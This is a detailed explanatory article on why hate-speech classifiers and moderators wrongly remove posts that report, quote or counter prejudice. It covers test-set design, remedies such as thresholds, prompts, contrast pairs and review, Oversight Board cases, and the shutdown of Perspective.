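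Hickey and colleagues mainly studied the effects of the replies. Newcomers who received counterspeech were slightly less likely to post elsewhere in the forum afterwards, with an average effect of 2%, while replies containing hate speech made them more likely to return. The effect of counterspeech was the same when they left out toxic replies, but toxic counterspeech attracted more toxic responses within the same discussion.

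### Building the test set

A test set should contain both real posts and posts written for the test. Real posts show how well a classifier handles slang, missing punctuation and long stories. Writing posts lets the team change one thing at a time. For each harmless post, the team can write the harmful half of a contrast pair, such as "My manager told me today that immigrants are lazy, and he's right" for the manager post. At least two annotators should label every post, with its context, before anyone runs the classifier.

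The team can then count a pair as correct only if the classifier flags the harmful post and passes the harmless one. A classifier that flags everything or nothing gets no pairs right. SiftNinja, which flagged 9% of HateCheck's hateful cases, would have done very badly on this measure despite its 80% accuracy on counterspeech.

The size of the set depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a false positive rate p measured on n posts, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

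margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a classifier wrongly labels 20% of one kind of harmless post as hateful, the margin of error on that rate is about eight percentage points with 90 test posts and four with 400. A team that wants a four-point margin for each of reports, counterspeech, discussion and reclaimed slurs therefore needs about 400 posts of each kind, or 1,600 in total. If that is too expensive, the team should put most of its effort into the kinds its classifier will meet most often, and report the margins of error for the rest.

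The formula is valid only if the posts are independent, and sentences made from one template aren't. Each HateCheck template produced seven to eight cases on average, so the 173 cases in F20 may come from only about two dozen different sentences. A classifier that fails on one version of a sentence will often fail on the others. Paschalides and colleagues therefore grouped the cases by template when they calculated margins. A small team would do better to write 100 different sentences than to write 15 and repeat each one for seven target groups.

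The team also has to keep contrast pairs and near copies on the same side of the split between training and test data. If the classifier trains on a post and is tested on an edited version of it, its score will be higher than it should be. One dataset that Paschalides and colleagues used includes posts that annotators had minimally edited to reverse the label, and the official split put some originals and their edits on opposite sides. The researchers had to remove 14.7% of the training texts to fix this.

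Finally, the team should run the test at the score threshold the platform will use, set beforehand using other data. Röttger and colleagues counted a Perspective score above 50% as a flag, while the reclaimed-slur audit used 70%. For each kind of harmless post, the team should report the number tested and the false positive rate with its margin of error, alongside the true positive rate at the same threshold.

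## Reducing the false positives

A team whose classifier flags reports and counterspeech can move the threshold, tell a language model the rule, add examples, retrain on contrast pairs or test cases, add a second classifier, or have people check the flags. These remedies are listed roughly from cheapest to most expensive, and any of them can also let more hate through.

### Moving the threshold

Raising the score at which a classifier flags a post requires no new data, but it doesn't change how the classifier ranks posts.

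| Post | Score |
|---|---|
| "Immigrants are lazy." | 0.84 |
| "My manager told me today that immigrants are lazy." | 0.78 |
| "Funny how they only turned up once the benefits did." | 0.61 |

A threshold of 0.8 avoids flagging the manager post, but it also misses the third post, which expresses prejudice in less obvious words. No threshold flags the first and third posts without also flagging the second.

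AUROC measures how well a threshold on the classifier's score can separate harmful posts from harmless ones. It is the probability that a random harmful post scores higher than a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The team should calculate it with reports and counterspeech as the only harmless posts. Otherwise, a high AUROC may only show that the classifier can distinguish abuse from unrelated posts, such as recipes.

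Some services score several categories, and choosing which ones count is just as easy. Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025), in *Classification is a RAG problem*, ran OpenAI's moderation service on HateCheck. The service wrongly flagged 413 of the 1,165 harmless cases when a flag in any category counted, and 23 when only its two hate categories counted. It caught every hateful case under both settings. The same change cut Perspective's false positives from 521 to 249 but raised the number of hateful cases it missed from 218 to 482.

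The team can also use the threshold as a baseline for judging other remedies. Suppose a new prompt halves the false positives but misses 10% of the hateful posts the classifier used to catch. The team should go back to the old prompt and raise the threshold until the classifier misses the same 10%. If that also halves the false positives, the new prompt is no better than a higher threshold.

### Telling a language model the rule

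A team can give a language model a new rule without retraining it. Gligorić and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 with four prompts.

- **Plain:** the prompt asks whether a text is hateful, and defines hateful content as content that expresses, incites or promotes hate based on race, gender or another listed characteristic.
- **Rule:** the prompt adds that a text is hateful only if it uses hateful language, and that quoting or paraphrasing hate speech to counter it isn't hateful.
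- **Examples:** the prompt leaves out the rule and adds five labelled texts. Three are hateful, such as a claim that gay people are a burden to society. The other two repeat a hateful claim in order to reject it.
- **Everything:** the prompt combines the rule and the examples, defines use and mention, and tells the model to think step by step. Each example first states whether the hateful language is used or mentioned, then gives the label.

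| Prompt | False positive rate on counterspeech | True positive rate on hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8.89% | 80.00% |
| Rule | 5.41% | 78.81% |
| Examples | 5.02% | 78.81% |
| Everything | 1.55% | 77.61% |

(The paper prints 79.81% for the two middle true positive rates, but the relative drop it reports, 1.49%, gives 78.81%.)

The full prompt removed 83% of the false positives and lost 3% of the true positives. No prompt included the rule and the examples without the reasoning, so the experiment can't show how much the reasoning contributed.

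The counts also seem to have been small. The reported 82.61% reduction in false positives matches 19 out of 23, and the reported 2.99% loss of true positives matches 2 out of 67. If those are the counts, the figure for lost true positives is based on two posts, and the real loss could be zero or several times larger.

The same approach worked less well on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model. The full prompt removed 78% of the false positives on hate speech and lost 4% of the true positives. In the parallel test on misinformation, it removed 73% of the false positives but lost 27% of the true positives, while GPT-4 lost under 3%.

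This prompt's rule exempts only mentions that counter hate, and both harmless examples openly disapprove of what they repeat. Before using the prompt for reports, a team should add an explicit exemption for them and include paired reports like those in the annotators' worked examples. The experiment didn't test any reports, so the effect on them is unknown.

### How many posts the prompt spares and misses

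The full prompt lowers the false positive rate by 7.34 percentage points and the true positive rate by 2.39. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many posts of each kind the classifier sees. For 10,000 posts that contain hateful phrases:

harmless posts spared = mentions × 0.0734

extra hateful posts missed = uses × 0.0239

| Uses per mention | Uses | Mentions | Harmless posts spared | Extra hateful posts missed |
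|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 367 | 120 |
| About 3 | 7,543 | 2,457 | 180 | 180 |
| 9 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 73 | 215 |

The prompt would spare as many posts as it missed if there were about 3.07 uses per mention (0.0734 / 0.0239). Yu and colleagues searched Reddit for hate words and found about 2.4 hateful comments for every piece of counterspeech. At that ratio, the prompt would spare slightly more posts than it missed.

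This calculation treats a wrong removal and a missed hateful post as equally bad. If a team considers removing a victim's account of abuse twice as bad, the balance moves to about six uses per mention. If it considers missing a hateful post twice as bad, the balance moves to about 1.5. Severity matters too, because a missed threat does more damage than a missed mild insult, and the rates don't show which kind GPT-4 missed.

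The calculation also leaves out posts without hateful phrases, where the prompt might change the errors too, and it assumes that people on a platform write counterspeech the way experts do. The loss of true positives is also uncertain. If GPT-4 had lost four of 67 instead of two, the break-even point would be about 1.5 uses per mention.

### Definitions that help some models and hurt others

*Policy Over Purpose* reports less encouraging results. Its researchers asked models whether a slur was reclaimed or derogatory, first without definitions of the two uses and then with them. The definitions raised F1 for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and two moderation models, one from OpenAI and Google's ShieldGemma. They lowered it for Llama 3 and WildChat, whose changed labels were more often wrong than right. LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard have fixed output categories, so the researchers couldn't use definitions to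 steer them.

When researchers added a statement that reclaimed language isn't a violation, ShieldGemma's F1 for recognising reclaimed slurs rose from 0.45 to 0.64. ShieldGemma returns the probability that a post violates a policy. That probability fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, and the researchers conclude that ShieldGemma hadn't become better at telling them apart. Raising the threshold for flagging a post might have had a similar effect. The larger fall for reclaimed posts may reflect some real improvement, or derogatory posts may have started so close to the maximum that the statement moved their scores less.

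The models' explanations are also poor evidence that they understood the definitions, because a model can repeat the words of a rule whichever label it chooses. "Reclamatory" appeared only in the prompt with definitions, yet it became the most characteristic word in explanations of why a post containing the n-word was derogatory.

Paschalides and colleagues found similarly mixed results for hate speech. They tested seven models on posts from four datasets, with and without each dataset's definition. Of the 28 comparisons, eight showed a significant gain in agreement with the dataset's labels, eight a significant loss, and 12 no clear change. With the definition, one small model changed its answer on 21% of the posts in one dataset, correcting its answer on 7% and getting another 14% wrong. In some of those apparent mistakes, the model may have applied the definition correctly to a post that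 was mislabelled.

Gligorić and colleagues probably got better results because their rule addressed one known error and they used a stronger model than most of those seven. A general definition of hate speech gives a model much more to reinterpret. A short rule about reports and counterspeech therefore seems a better first attempt than a long policy, but the team still has to test it on its own model.

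Some models also keep to their original judgement when given a more permissive policy. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) first asked two small, older models to remove or allow posts without giving them a policy. They then supplied one that removed only explicit dehumanisation of people with protected characteristics. Llama 3.1 reversed 50.9% of its removals and Mistral reversed 73.4%. These figures may exaggerate the resistance, because the measure seems to count every post the model first removed, including any that the new policy would also remove.

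### Models that read a written policy

Developers now train some models specifically to label a post according to a supplied policy. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) describe one such model in *CoPE*, with a training method intended to teach it to interpret policies rather than memorise one. They report that CoPE is at least as accurate as frontier models in seven areas of harm and runs on a single consumer graphics card. But Paschalides and colleagues found that supplying each dataset's definition lowered CoPE's agreement with the labels on three of their four datasets.

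OpenAI released two such models in October 2025. In an internal test with several policies at once, the larger one was right about every policy for 46.3% of texts, compared with 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking, according to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). A text counted as wrong if any of its labels was wrong, so the models did better on individual decisions than these figures suggest. OpenAI gives no separate results for quoted or reported speech. It warns that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can do better than these models, so a carefully labelled dataset is worth building even if a policy-reading model is available.

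The evidence on quotation is better for the system that Willats and colleagues built. For each post, it looks up the relevant parts of a written hate speech policy, and a language model decides whether the post violates them. On HateCheck, it caught 99.3% of the hateful cases and wrongly flagged 43 of the harmless ones (3.7%). Even if all 43 were counterspeech, it would have got 271 of the 314 counterspeech cases right, or 86%. But OpenAI's service did slightly better with its hate categories alone, so a model doesn't need a customer's written policy to pass these tests. HateCheck doesn't test plain reports, so neither result covers them.

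A written policy is attractive mainly because a team can edit it. Willats and colleagues made HateCheck-style cases for three more groups, including Trump voters and furries (fans of animal characters with human traits). They added all three to the list of protected groups, then removed them one at a time. After they removed furries, the system correctly passed 99% of the cases about them. But both kinds of error increased for Trump voters, who were still on the list. The system caught 86% of the hateful cases about Trump voters, down from 94%, and passed 75% of the harmless ones, down from 85%. A team that adds an exemption for reports should therefore rerun its whole test set, including the posts unrelated to reports.

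### Whether a looser rule lets disguised hate through

Gligorić and colleagues warn that a rule protecting counterspeech could also protect harmful posts that take the form of counterspeech. Their experiment doesn't measure this risk, because the hateful texts were the statements that the experts had answered, and nobody had written them to look like quotations.

Paschalides and colleagues tested models on a dataset of texts that people wrote to fool hate speech classifiers. The dataset's labelling policy doesn't count a text as hate speech if it merely reports or rejects hate. In one version of the test, models applied the whole policy and gave one answer. In the other, they used the same policy but answered separate questions, including whether the text intentionally expresses the hate or merely reports or rejects it.

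Laya, a small model that chooses from a fixed set of answers, caught 55% of the hateful texts with one question and 28% with separate questions. It usually missed them because it answered that the hate wasn't intentional. GPT-6 Sol's macro F1 was about 0.90 either way, and it caught more of the hate with separate questions. Weak models may mislabel a lot of hate as reporting, while strong ones seem able to exclude reporting without making that mistake. The separate questions didn't significantly improve Sol's overall performance on any dataset, so a team using a similar model may not need them.

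HateCheck doesn't test reports that approve of the prejudice they repeat, such as "Dad reckons immigrants are lazy, and he's not wrong". A team can write about 100 of these, run them with the old and new prompts, and count how many only the new prompt lets through. If there are many, the rule is probably too broad. For HateCheck, Paschalides and colleagues told the models that a quotation is "not automatically exempt if the resulting expression remains abusive". That wording is worth copying, although it won't help with an account that posts only quotations without comment.

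### Adding examples

Five fixed examples cut GPT-4's false positives on counterspeech by 43%, but they can't resemble every post, so another option is to look up different examples for each post. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) retrieved the five past posts most similar to each new post and added them, along with the decisions made on them, to the input of Laya and a similar model, Jev.

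Jev generally became better at telling violations from other posts. Laya often flagged more or fewer posts without becoming better at telling them apart, so changing the threshold could have had much the same effect.

This method could increase false positives among posts that report prejudice. The past posts most similar to "My manager told me today that immigrants are lazy" may well be attacks that say "immigrants are lazy", all of which moderators removed. The team can reduce this risk by storing contrast pairs, so that the search is likely to find a report along with the matching attack.

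Retraining a language model on examples takes more resources and may not help. Barreto and colleagues also fine-tuned their two models on 1,500 examples labelled under the permissive policy. The share of removals that the policy reversed rose from 50.9% to 60.6% for Llama but fell from 73.4% to 64.0% for Mistral.

### Training on contrast pairs and test cases

Contrast pairs should teach a classifier which words change the label. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022), Sen, Samory and colleagues trained BERT models with and without such pairs, then tested them on HateCheck and on posts that mention women or other groups. The table gives the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged, then the share of harmful posts missed.

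| Test | Original posts only | With contrast pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, posts that mention groups | 36%, 44% | 43%, 24% |
| Sexism, posts with gendered words | 16%, 64% | 37%, 33% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24%, 35% | 8%, 13% |
| Sexism, HateCheck cases about women | 32%, 57% | 49%, 41% |

The pairs reduced the share of missed posts in every test but raised the false positive rate in three of the four. The type of edit probably explains much of the increase. If people make a sexist post harmless by replacing "women" with another word, the classifier learns to treat "women" as a sign of sexism. On HateCheck, models trained only on such pairs had the highest false positive rates. For hate speech, mixing in other edits, such as added negations, lowered the rate without reducing F1.

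These results are another reason to keep the group and the claim the same when pairing a report with an attack. Sen and colleagues worried about people who report abuse, but they didn't measure errors on reports separately. Their sexism posts came from EXIST, whose yes/no label counts reports as sexist, so a model that flagged a report in that test was marked correct.

In *Checking HATECHECK*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) trained BERT models on one of two collections of ordinary tweets, then on half of the available cases from the HateCheck test suite. In each run they left out one of the 29 tests, one of the seven target groups, or one of the 11 classes of related tests.

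| What they tested | Effect of training on HateCheck |
|---|---|
| A target group they had left out | Large improvement |
| A single test they had left out | Smaller improvement |
| A whole class of tests they had left out | No improvement |
| Ordinary tweets | Significantly worse |

The models learned to handle new groups in familiar sentences and new tests that resembled those they had trained on, but not new classes of sentence. A classifier trained on HateCheck's counterspeech may therefore still flag the manager post.

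The losses on ordinary tweets were sometimes extreme. For one hateful tweet containing a homophobic slur, the probability a model gave the correct label fell from 98% to 0.2%. The models trained on HateCheck last and may have forgotten some of what they had learned from the tweets. Mixing the two kinds of data might reduce the damage, but a team would have to check that on ordinary posts and new test cases.

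### Adding a second classifier

The French team's two-stage classifier did better overall than its three-class one. One way to reduce false positives is to run the first classifier on every post, then run a stronger one on only the flagged posts to determine whether the author endorses the prejudice. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a similar arrangement for subjects such as biology and self-harm, in which small, fast classifiers find the relevant content and a slower reasoning model reviews it.

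Having the stronger model read only the flagged posts is much cheaper than having it read everything. On HateCheck's short texts, Paschalides and colleagues paid $0.033 per 1,000 texts for Jev and $1.177 for GPT-6 Sol. At those prices, a million posts would cost $1,177 with Sol alone. If Jev read them all and passed the 3% it flagged to Sol, the total would be about $68. Longer posts would raise these costs, as would including parent posts.

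The second classifier can clear flagged posts but can't recover hateful posts that the first one missed. If the first catches 90% of hateful posts and the second keeps 97% of those, the pair catches about 87%. The team can lower the first classifier's threshold to compensate, since the second will check the extra flags.

Sending on only the first classifier's low-confidence decisions would further reduce the number of posts the second has to check. In an exploratory test, Paschalides and colleagues improved results on all three datasets by sending Laya's least confident decisions to Sol. But a classifier can misjudge a quoted insult with high confidence. When Llama kept a removal despite Barreto and colleagues' permissive policy, its average confidence was 80%. Mazzoni and Failla found that Jev's confidence helped identify its errors in several settings, but Laya's was less useful. Sending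 every flagged post to the second classifier is therefore safer.

### Human review

Human review costs far more than a second classifier. Rahman and colleagues paid crowd workers 17 cents per judgement. At that rate, one judgement on each of the 30,000 flagged posts in the last example would cost $5,100, compared with about $35 for Sol. Trained moderators would probably cost more.

*Policy Over Purpose* recommends human review where the meaning of a post depends on who wrote it, because no definition in a prompt can supply that information. This applies to reclaimed slurs and to quotations posted without comment. Sol can't use the account's other posts as evidence unless the team supplies them, and even then a policy may not specify how to weigh them.

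A team with a second classifier could send human reviewers only the flagged posts that the classifier labels "can't tell" on endorsement. If those were a tenth of the flagged posts, review would cost about $510. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the posts that the second classifier confirmed as hateful, since the same quoted words may have triggered both classifiers.

Reviewers need the parent post and the annotators' questions, or they may make the same mistake as the classifier, as users did in Lee, Gligorić and colleagues' study. Reviewers should also answer the questions before they see the classifier's label. The team can then add some of the posts that reviewers clear to its training data and keep the others for the next test.

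## What wrong removals do on platforms

In August 2021, an Indigenous North American artist posted a picture of a wampum belt, an artwork of woven shells, on Facebook. The belt's title, "Kill the Indian/ Save the Man", quotes a slogan behind the boarding schools that took Indigenous children from their families. The artist linked the belt to the recent discovery of unmarked graves at one such school in Canada, and wrote that the "sole purpose is to bring awareness to this horrific story". The next day, Meta removed the post as hate speech.

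The Oversight Board's *Wampum belt* decision reconstructs how this happened. The Board chooses a few cases from the appeals users send it. Meta must follow its ruling on a post but can decline its recommendations. Because the Board looks for cases that raise a problem, its cases can show how wrong removals happen but not how common they are.

### Removals that the Board overturned

Nobody had reported the artwork. One classifier had low confidence that the post broke the rules. Another predicted that many people might see it, so Meta's system sent it to a human reviewer, who removed it. A second reviewer rejected the artist's appeal. Checking posts with a large expected audience limits the spread of hate, but it also puts popular counterspeech at greater risk of wrongful removal.

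The Board thought the quotation marks around the title should have made the reviewers look more closely. The rest of the post showed that the artist sided with the victims, so the Board would have found its purpose clear even without an explicit statement. But Meta had instructed reviewers in its internal guidance to lean towards removal when the intent was unclear, and had given them little help in recognising counterspeech.

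Meta restored the post on August 27 but didn't tell the artist until September 30. Meta promised in *Oversight Board Selects Case Regarding a Post Depicting Indigenous Artwork* to tell users when an appeal to the Board had led it to correct a mistake. It did not firmly commit to measuring how accurately it handles posts that condemn hate.

In the Oversight Board's *Nazi quote* case (2021), a user posted, without comment, a quotation about appealing to emotions instead of intellect, wrongly attributed to the Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels. The user wanted to compare the quotation with Donald Trump's presidency, and friends' comments suggest that they understood. Meta removed the post under its rule on dangerous individuals because it treated any quotation from such a person as support unless the user said otherwise. The Board doesn't mention whether a classifier found the post, but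 nobody had reported it.

The Board accepted that a platform may need to remove some posts that lack context. In this case, though, the quotation's content, the country, the election campaign and the friends' comments all suggested that the post was meant as criticism, but Meta's reviewers judged only the post itself.

According to Meta's *Case on a Nazi quote*, the company promised to say in its public rules that it may remove posts whose intent is unclear. This told users about the default without changing it. In December 2023, the Board overturned the removal of four more posts with a quotation attributed to Goebbels. Meta's *Goebbels Quote Bundle* (2023) describes the posts as neutral and informative. Meta restored them only after it learned of the appeals to the Board, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *The Case of Goebbels quote* (2024).

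People also invent quotations to mock their opponents. The Oversight Board's *United States posts discussing abortion* (2023) covers three such posts. One mocked lawmakers who had proposed the death penalty for abortion, describing them as "so pro-life we'll kill you dead if you get an abortion". Another made a similar joke about the same proposal, and the third mocked supporters of abortion rights. A classifier for hostile speech flagged all three with low confidence. Across the three cases, six of seven human reviews wrongly found a death threat.

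Meta attributed the mistakes to individual reviewers and said its procedures were sound. But reviewers didn't have to record their reasons, so Meta couldn't explain why they had made the same mistake. None of them worked in the region where the users had posted, and the Board thought they might have missed the political context.

Meta reported one useful experiment, in which it examined a sample of posts that its hostile speech classifier had removed automatically, found the types with the most mistakes, and tested leaving some of those types up. The Board also asked for the data Meta uses to check its accuracy. In its *Abortion Content Bundle* (2023), Meta offered access to a library of public posts and promised to consider sharing more, but the library only includes posts that are still up, so it can't show how many removals were wrong.

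The Oversight Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur*, from December 2025, describes a more recent case, in which a user called a politician's supporters "tugeges". Meta had put the word on its slur list as an insult to the Kikuyu ethnic group, but many Kenyans also use it for anyone who votes out of blind loyalty. Meta's software removed the comment before any person had read it and put a strike on the user's account. A reviewer then upheld the removal. Meta took the word off the list after the Board asked about it, and the user got the comment back five months after posting it.

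That comment was an insult, but a slur list catches quotations as well.

Context can also disappear when a platform splits up a post. In September 2025, a Brazilian user posted nine images on Instagram in honour of older lesbian couples. The Oversight Board's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* explains that two of the images contained a reclaimed slur, but Meta removed a different one that contained no slur. In an earlier case, the Board found that Meta's review tool didn't show moderators all the images in a multi-image post. A user who quotes an insult in one image and condemns it in the next could lose the first image for the same reason.

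### Who loses posts

Black and trans users are more likely than others to have posts removed that break no rules, according to research cited by Gunturi and colleagues. They also cite reports that Facebook and Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, removed Black users' posts describing racism. Some users were locked out of their accounts for hours or days, and others were banned permanently. In a survey they cite, about 43% of Black people who regularly use social media felt anxious about discussing race publicly online. Harassment by other users could cause much of that anxiety, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of removals.

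Gunturi and colleagues give the direction of the difference in removals but not its size. It is also hard to tell from users' descriptions whether a classifier or a reviewer made the mistake. Platforms often send a vague explanation or none, and a removal can have several causes. For instance, large numbers of hostile users may report a post about racism, and the burst of activity may lead an automated system to send it for review, but the author sees only that the post is gone.

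A platform could separate these causes with its own records. In the wampum belt case, Meta knew which classifiers had flagged the post, how many reviewers had seen it and that nobody had reported it. It told the Board that it keeps classifiers' predictions for at least 90 days. To find out whose posts are wrongly removed and why, a platform could take a random sample of removals, have experts relabel them, and compare the errors by topic, language and source of the flag.

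Testing classifiers on their own isolates one cause of wrong removals. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews a decade of research on Perspective and reports that, besides making errors on group names and reclaimed slurs, it disproportionately flagged African-American English. Its scores also differed between languages. It gave one abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Lee, Gligorić and colleagues found that human users also disproportionately flag accounts of racism, so replacing classifiers with people wouldn't necessarily protect them.

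The same group can suffer from both kinds of error. Hartmann and colleagues found in a 2025 audit that commercial services removed too much content related to LGBT people while missing implicit hate against them. A change that reduces one error may therefore increase the other for the same people.

Wrong removals can also affect what people post next. The Board warned that labelling an artist's account of an atrocity as hate speech insults the artist's dignity and may lead to self-censorship. Other users change their words to avoid moderation. A user in the abortion cases explained that some people write "unalive" instead of "kill". This may keep a post up, but it prevents them from quoting someone exactly.

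### Review after a flag

In the wampum belt and abortion cases, most of the human reviewers repeated the classifiers' mistakes. In an earlier Oversight Board decision on reclaimed slurs, three moderators wrongly found a violation even though the user had clearly stated their purpose. These cases can't be used to estimate how often reviewers err, because posts that reviewers restored had no reason to reach the Board. But they show that a second review may help little if the next reviewer gets the same instructions and limited context.

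Meta also told the Board that it generally requires two reviews to overturn a removal. In one abortion case, the first reviewer on appeal cleared the post, the next found a violation, and the post stayed down. The table shows how this rule would affect appealed removals if reviewers judged 80% of posts correctly, whether hateful or not, and made their mistakes independently.

| Appealed posts | Restored if one review is enough | Restored if two reviews must agree |
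|---|---|---|
| Wrongly removed | 80% | 64% |
| Correctly removed | 20% | 4% |

The rule keeps more hateful posts down, but also over a third of the wrongly removed ones. In practice, reviewers' mistakes aren't independent, since the same quoted insult can mislead both reviewers. That is another reason to give them the parent post and the annotators' questions.

Reviewers should also record why they allow a post. When the Board asked how often Meta wrongly removes posts that condemn hate, Meta had no ready sample to test, because reviewers marked posts only as violating or not. Meta objected that recording reasons takes time, so reviewers would get through fewer posts. It could limit the extra work by asking for reasons on only a random sample of flagged posts.

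### Asking the author

An author usually knows whether a post is quoting somebody, so a platform can ask. In the Kenyan case, the Board recommended warning users that a post may break the rules and giving them a chance to fix it. Meta had some experience with such prompts, but the Board described the information on how well they work as "still tentative".

If the prompt only offers a chance to edit, someone reporting prejudice by writing "My manager told me today that immigrants are lazy" may delete the manager's words, which are the evidence. The prompt should also offer an option such as "I'm reporting or criticising what someone else said". People who want to spread hate could choose it too, so the platform should pass the answer to a reviewer instead of automatically exempting the post. A user who ignores the prompt shouldn't lose a post whose purpose is already clear.

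In 2018, Meta tested letting some users appeal a removal a second time and add comments in a text box. Only 2% of the information they gave supported overturning the decision. Many users disagreed with the rules, expressed anger or wrote incomplete phrases, and reviewers couldn't always check the relevant comments. The 2% figure doesn't measure how many removals were wrong.

A test in December 2020 added a menu of reasons such as "I think Facebook misunderstood the context or intent of my post". Meta concluded that extra context could affect the outcome but didn't publish the size of the effect. A specific reason is probably more useful than an empty box because it gives the reviewer a claim to check against the post.

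By June 2026, Meta had introduced a way to add context to appeals on Facebook and Instagram, though the Board didn't know which countries and languages had it. Meta was still considering whether to prioritize appeals that cite a policy exception. Prioritizing them could matter a lot, because a post about the day's news may have few readers left by the time a reviewer restores it.

A warning screen harms a wrongly flagged author less than removal, because people can still choose to read the post. A screen suits posts that quote slurs, but a victim's account that quotes "immigrants are lazy" hardly needs one. A mistaken demotion is harder to correct if nobody tells the author. The Board's decisions contain no measured comparison of these options, so a platform should run its own, counting both how many people still see hateful posts and how many harmless posts remain available.

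In the first quarter of 2023, Meta removed or put a warning screen on 12.4 million Facebook posts under its violence policy and later restored about 315,000 of them (2.5%). On Instagram, it restored about 96,000 of 7.7 million (1.2%). These percentages aren't error rates, because many people never appeal and reviewers reject some valid appeals. They also cover all violent speech, so the rate for posts that quote a threat could be much higher.

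### Meta's change in January 2025

On January 7, 2025, Meta announced that it would treat hateful conduct as a less severe violation and rely less on automation to enforce that policy, supplementing its classifiers with user reports and other outside signals. Meta can still remove hateful posts automatically, and it still searches for them proactively in countries in crisis. It also searched proactively in Kenya ahead of the 2027 election, without formally designating a crisis there, and removed the "tugeges" comment as a result.

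The change could prevent some wrong removals. Nobody reported the wampum belt post, so a similar post might not be reviewed now. But user reports can also be wrong, and a group of hostile users can report a post because it describes racism. Reviewers or newer language models may then repeat the users' mistake.

Wrong removals continued. The Brazilian post dates from September 2025. The five posts with slurs that Meta restored in the case the Board decided in June 2026 date from between April and November 2025. One was a Hindi video about a 19th-century revolutionary, Udaiya Chamar, whose name includes a caste slur that Dalit communities have reclaimed. Only one of the five was in English.

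These cases can't show whether wrong removals became rarer overall. In 2024, the Board asked Meta to publish its accuracy checks in a form that allows comparison across languages or regions. Meta postponed the assessment until its teams had fully implemented the new approach. It later launched a new system for measuring accuracy but hadn't shared the data by June 2026. Nobody outside Meta can tell whether the trade-off was worthwhile without figures from before and after the change, both for posts wrongly removed and for hate left up.

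Meta's Oversight Board criticised how the company changed its hate speech policies, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board criticizes company's 'hastily announced' hate speech policy changes*.

### The cost of leaving hate up

CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that monitors online antisemitism, reports that in February 2026 the Oversight Board overturned Meta's decisions to leave up two posts that used monkey emojis to abuse Black people. The Board told Meta to audit its classifiers' training data and add examples with emojis. These posts express contempt without a hateful word, the reverse of a post that quotes an insult to report or condemn it.

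In the abortion decision, the Board also considered the danger of missing threats, noting that women, judges and medical staff had reported serious ones. It warned that allowing more violent rhetoric without studying the effect on the people threatened was "potentially disastrous". Women's rights campaigners complained that platforms overlook threats in coded language. Abuse can drive its targets out of a debate just as a wrong removal can, so counting removals alone would misrepresent who is able to speak.

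Platforms also have a commercial reason to tolerate some abuse. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spent less time on their feeds and saw fewer advertisements when toxic content was removed. A company may therefore benefit from removing fewer posts even where this doesn't help people who report prejudice.

### The end of Perspective

Smaller platforms and publishers often relied on Perspective instead of building a classifier. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and the New York Times used it to moderate comments. It will shut down on December 31, 2026. *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, from Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind Perspective, offers no help with moving to another service.

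The closure of Perspective removes a classifier with serious faults for this kind of work. Hartmann and colleagues note that it scored only the first 501 characters of a text. If a user quoted an insult in the opening lines and condemned it further down, the score might not reflect the condemnation. Google also retrained the model without announcing every change. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number marked toxic fell by 49%, so Perspective's results from different years aren't safely comparable.

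No single service replaces it, and the main alternatives have faults of their own.

| Replacement | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Open model that a team can run itself | Learned from Jigsaw's data, and scores swearing as toxic whatever the author's intent |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Free to use | Fixed categories, and OpenAI can change the model behind the same name |
| LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma | Open models that take a written policy | Results depend on the prompt, which teams seldom version carefully |

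The last two rows include systems that did poorly on reclaimed slurs in *Policy Over Purpose*, so switching from Perspective won't by itself protect the people whose posts it wrongly flagged. A team also can't keep its old threshold, because a score of 0.7 from one model doesn't mean the same as 0.7 from another.

Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. A team that still uses Perspective should also use it to score its own test posts before the shutdown, and save the scores with the date and threshold. The team can then check whether the replacement flags fewer posts that report or condemn prejudice while catching as much hate.
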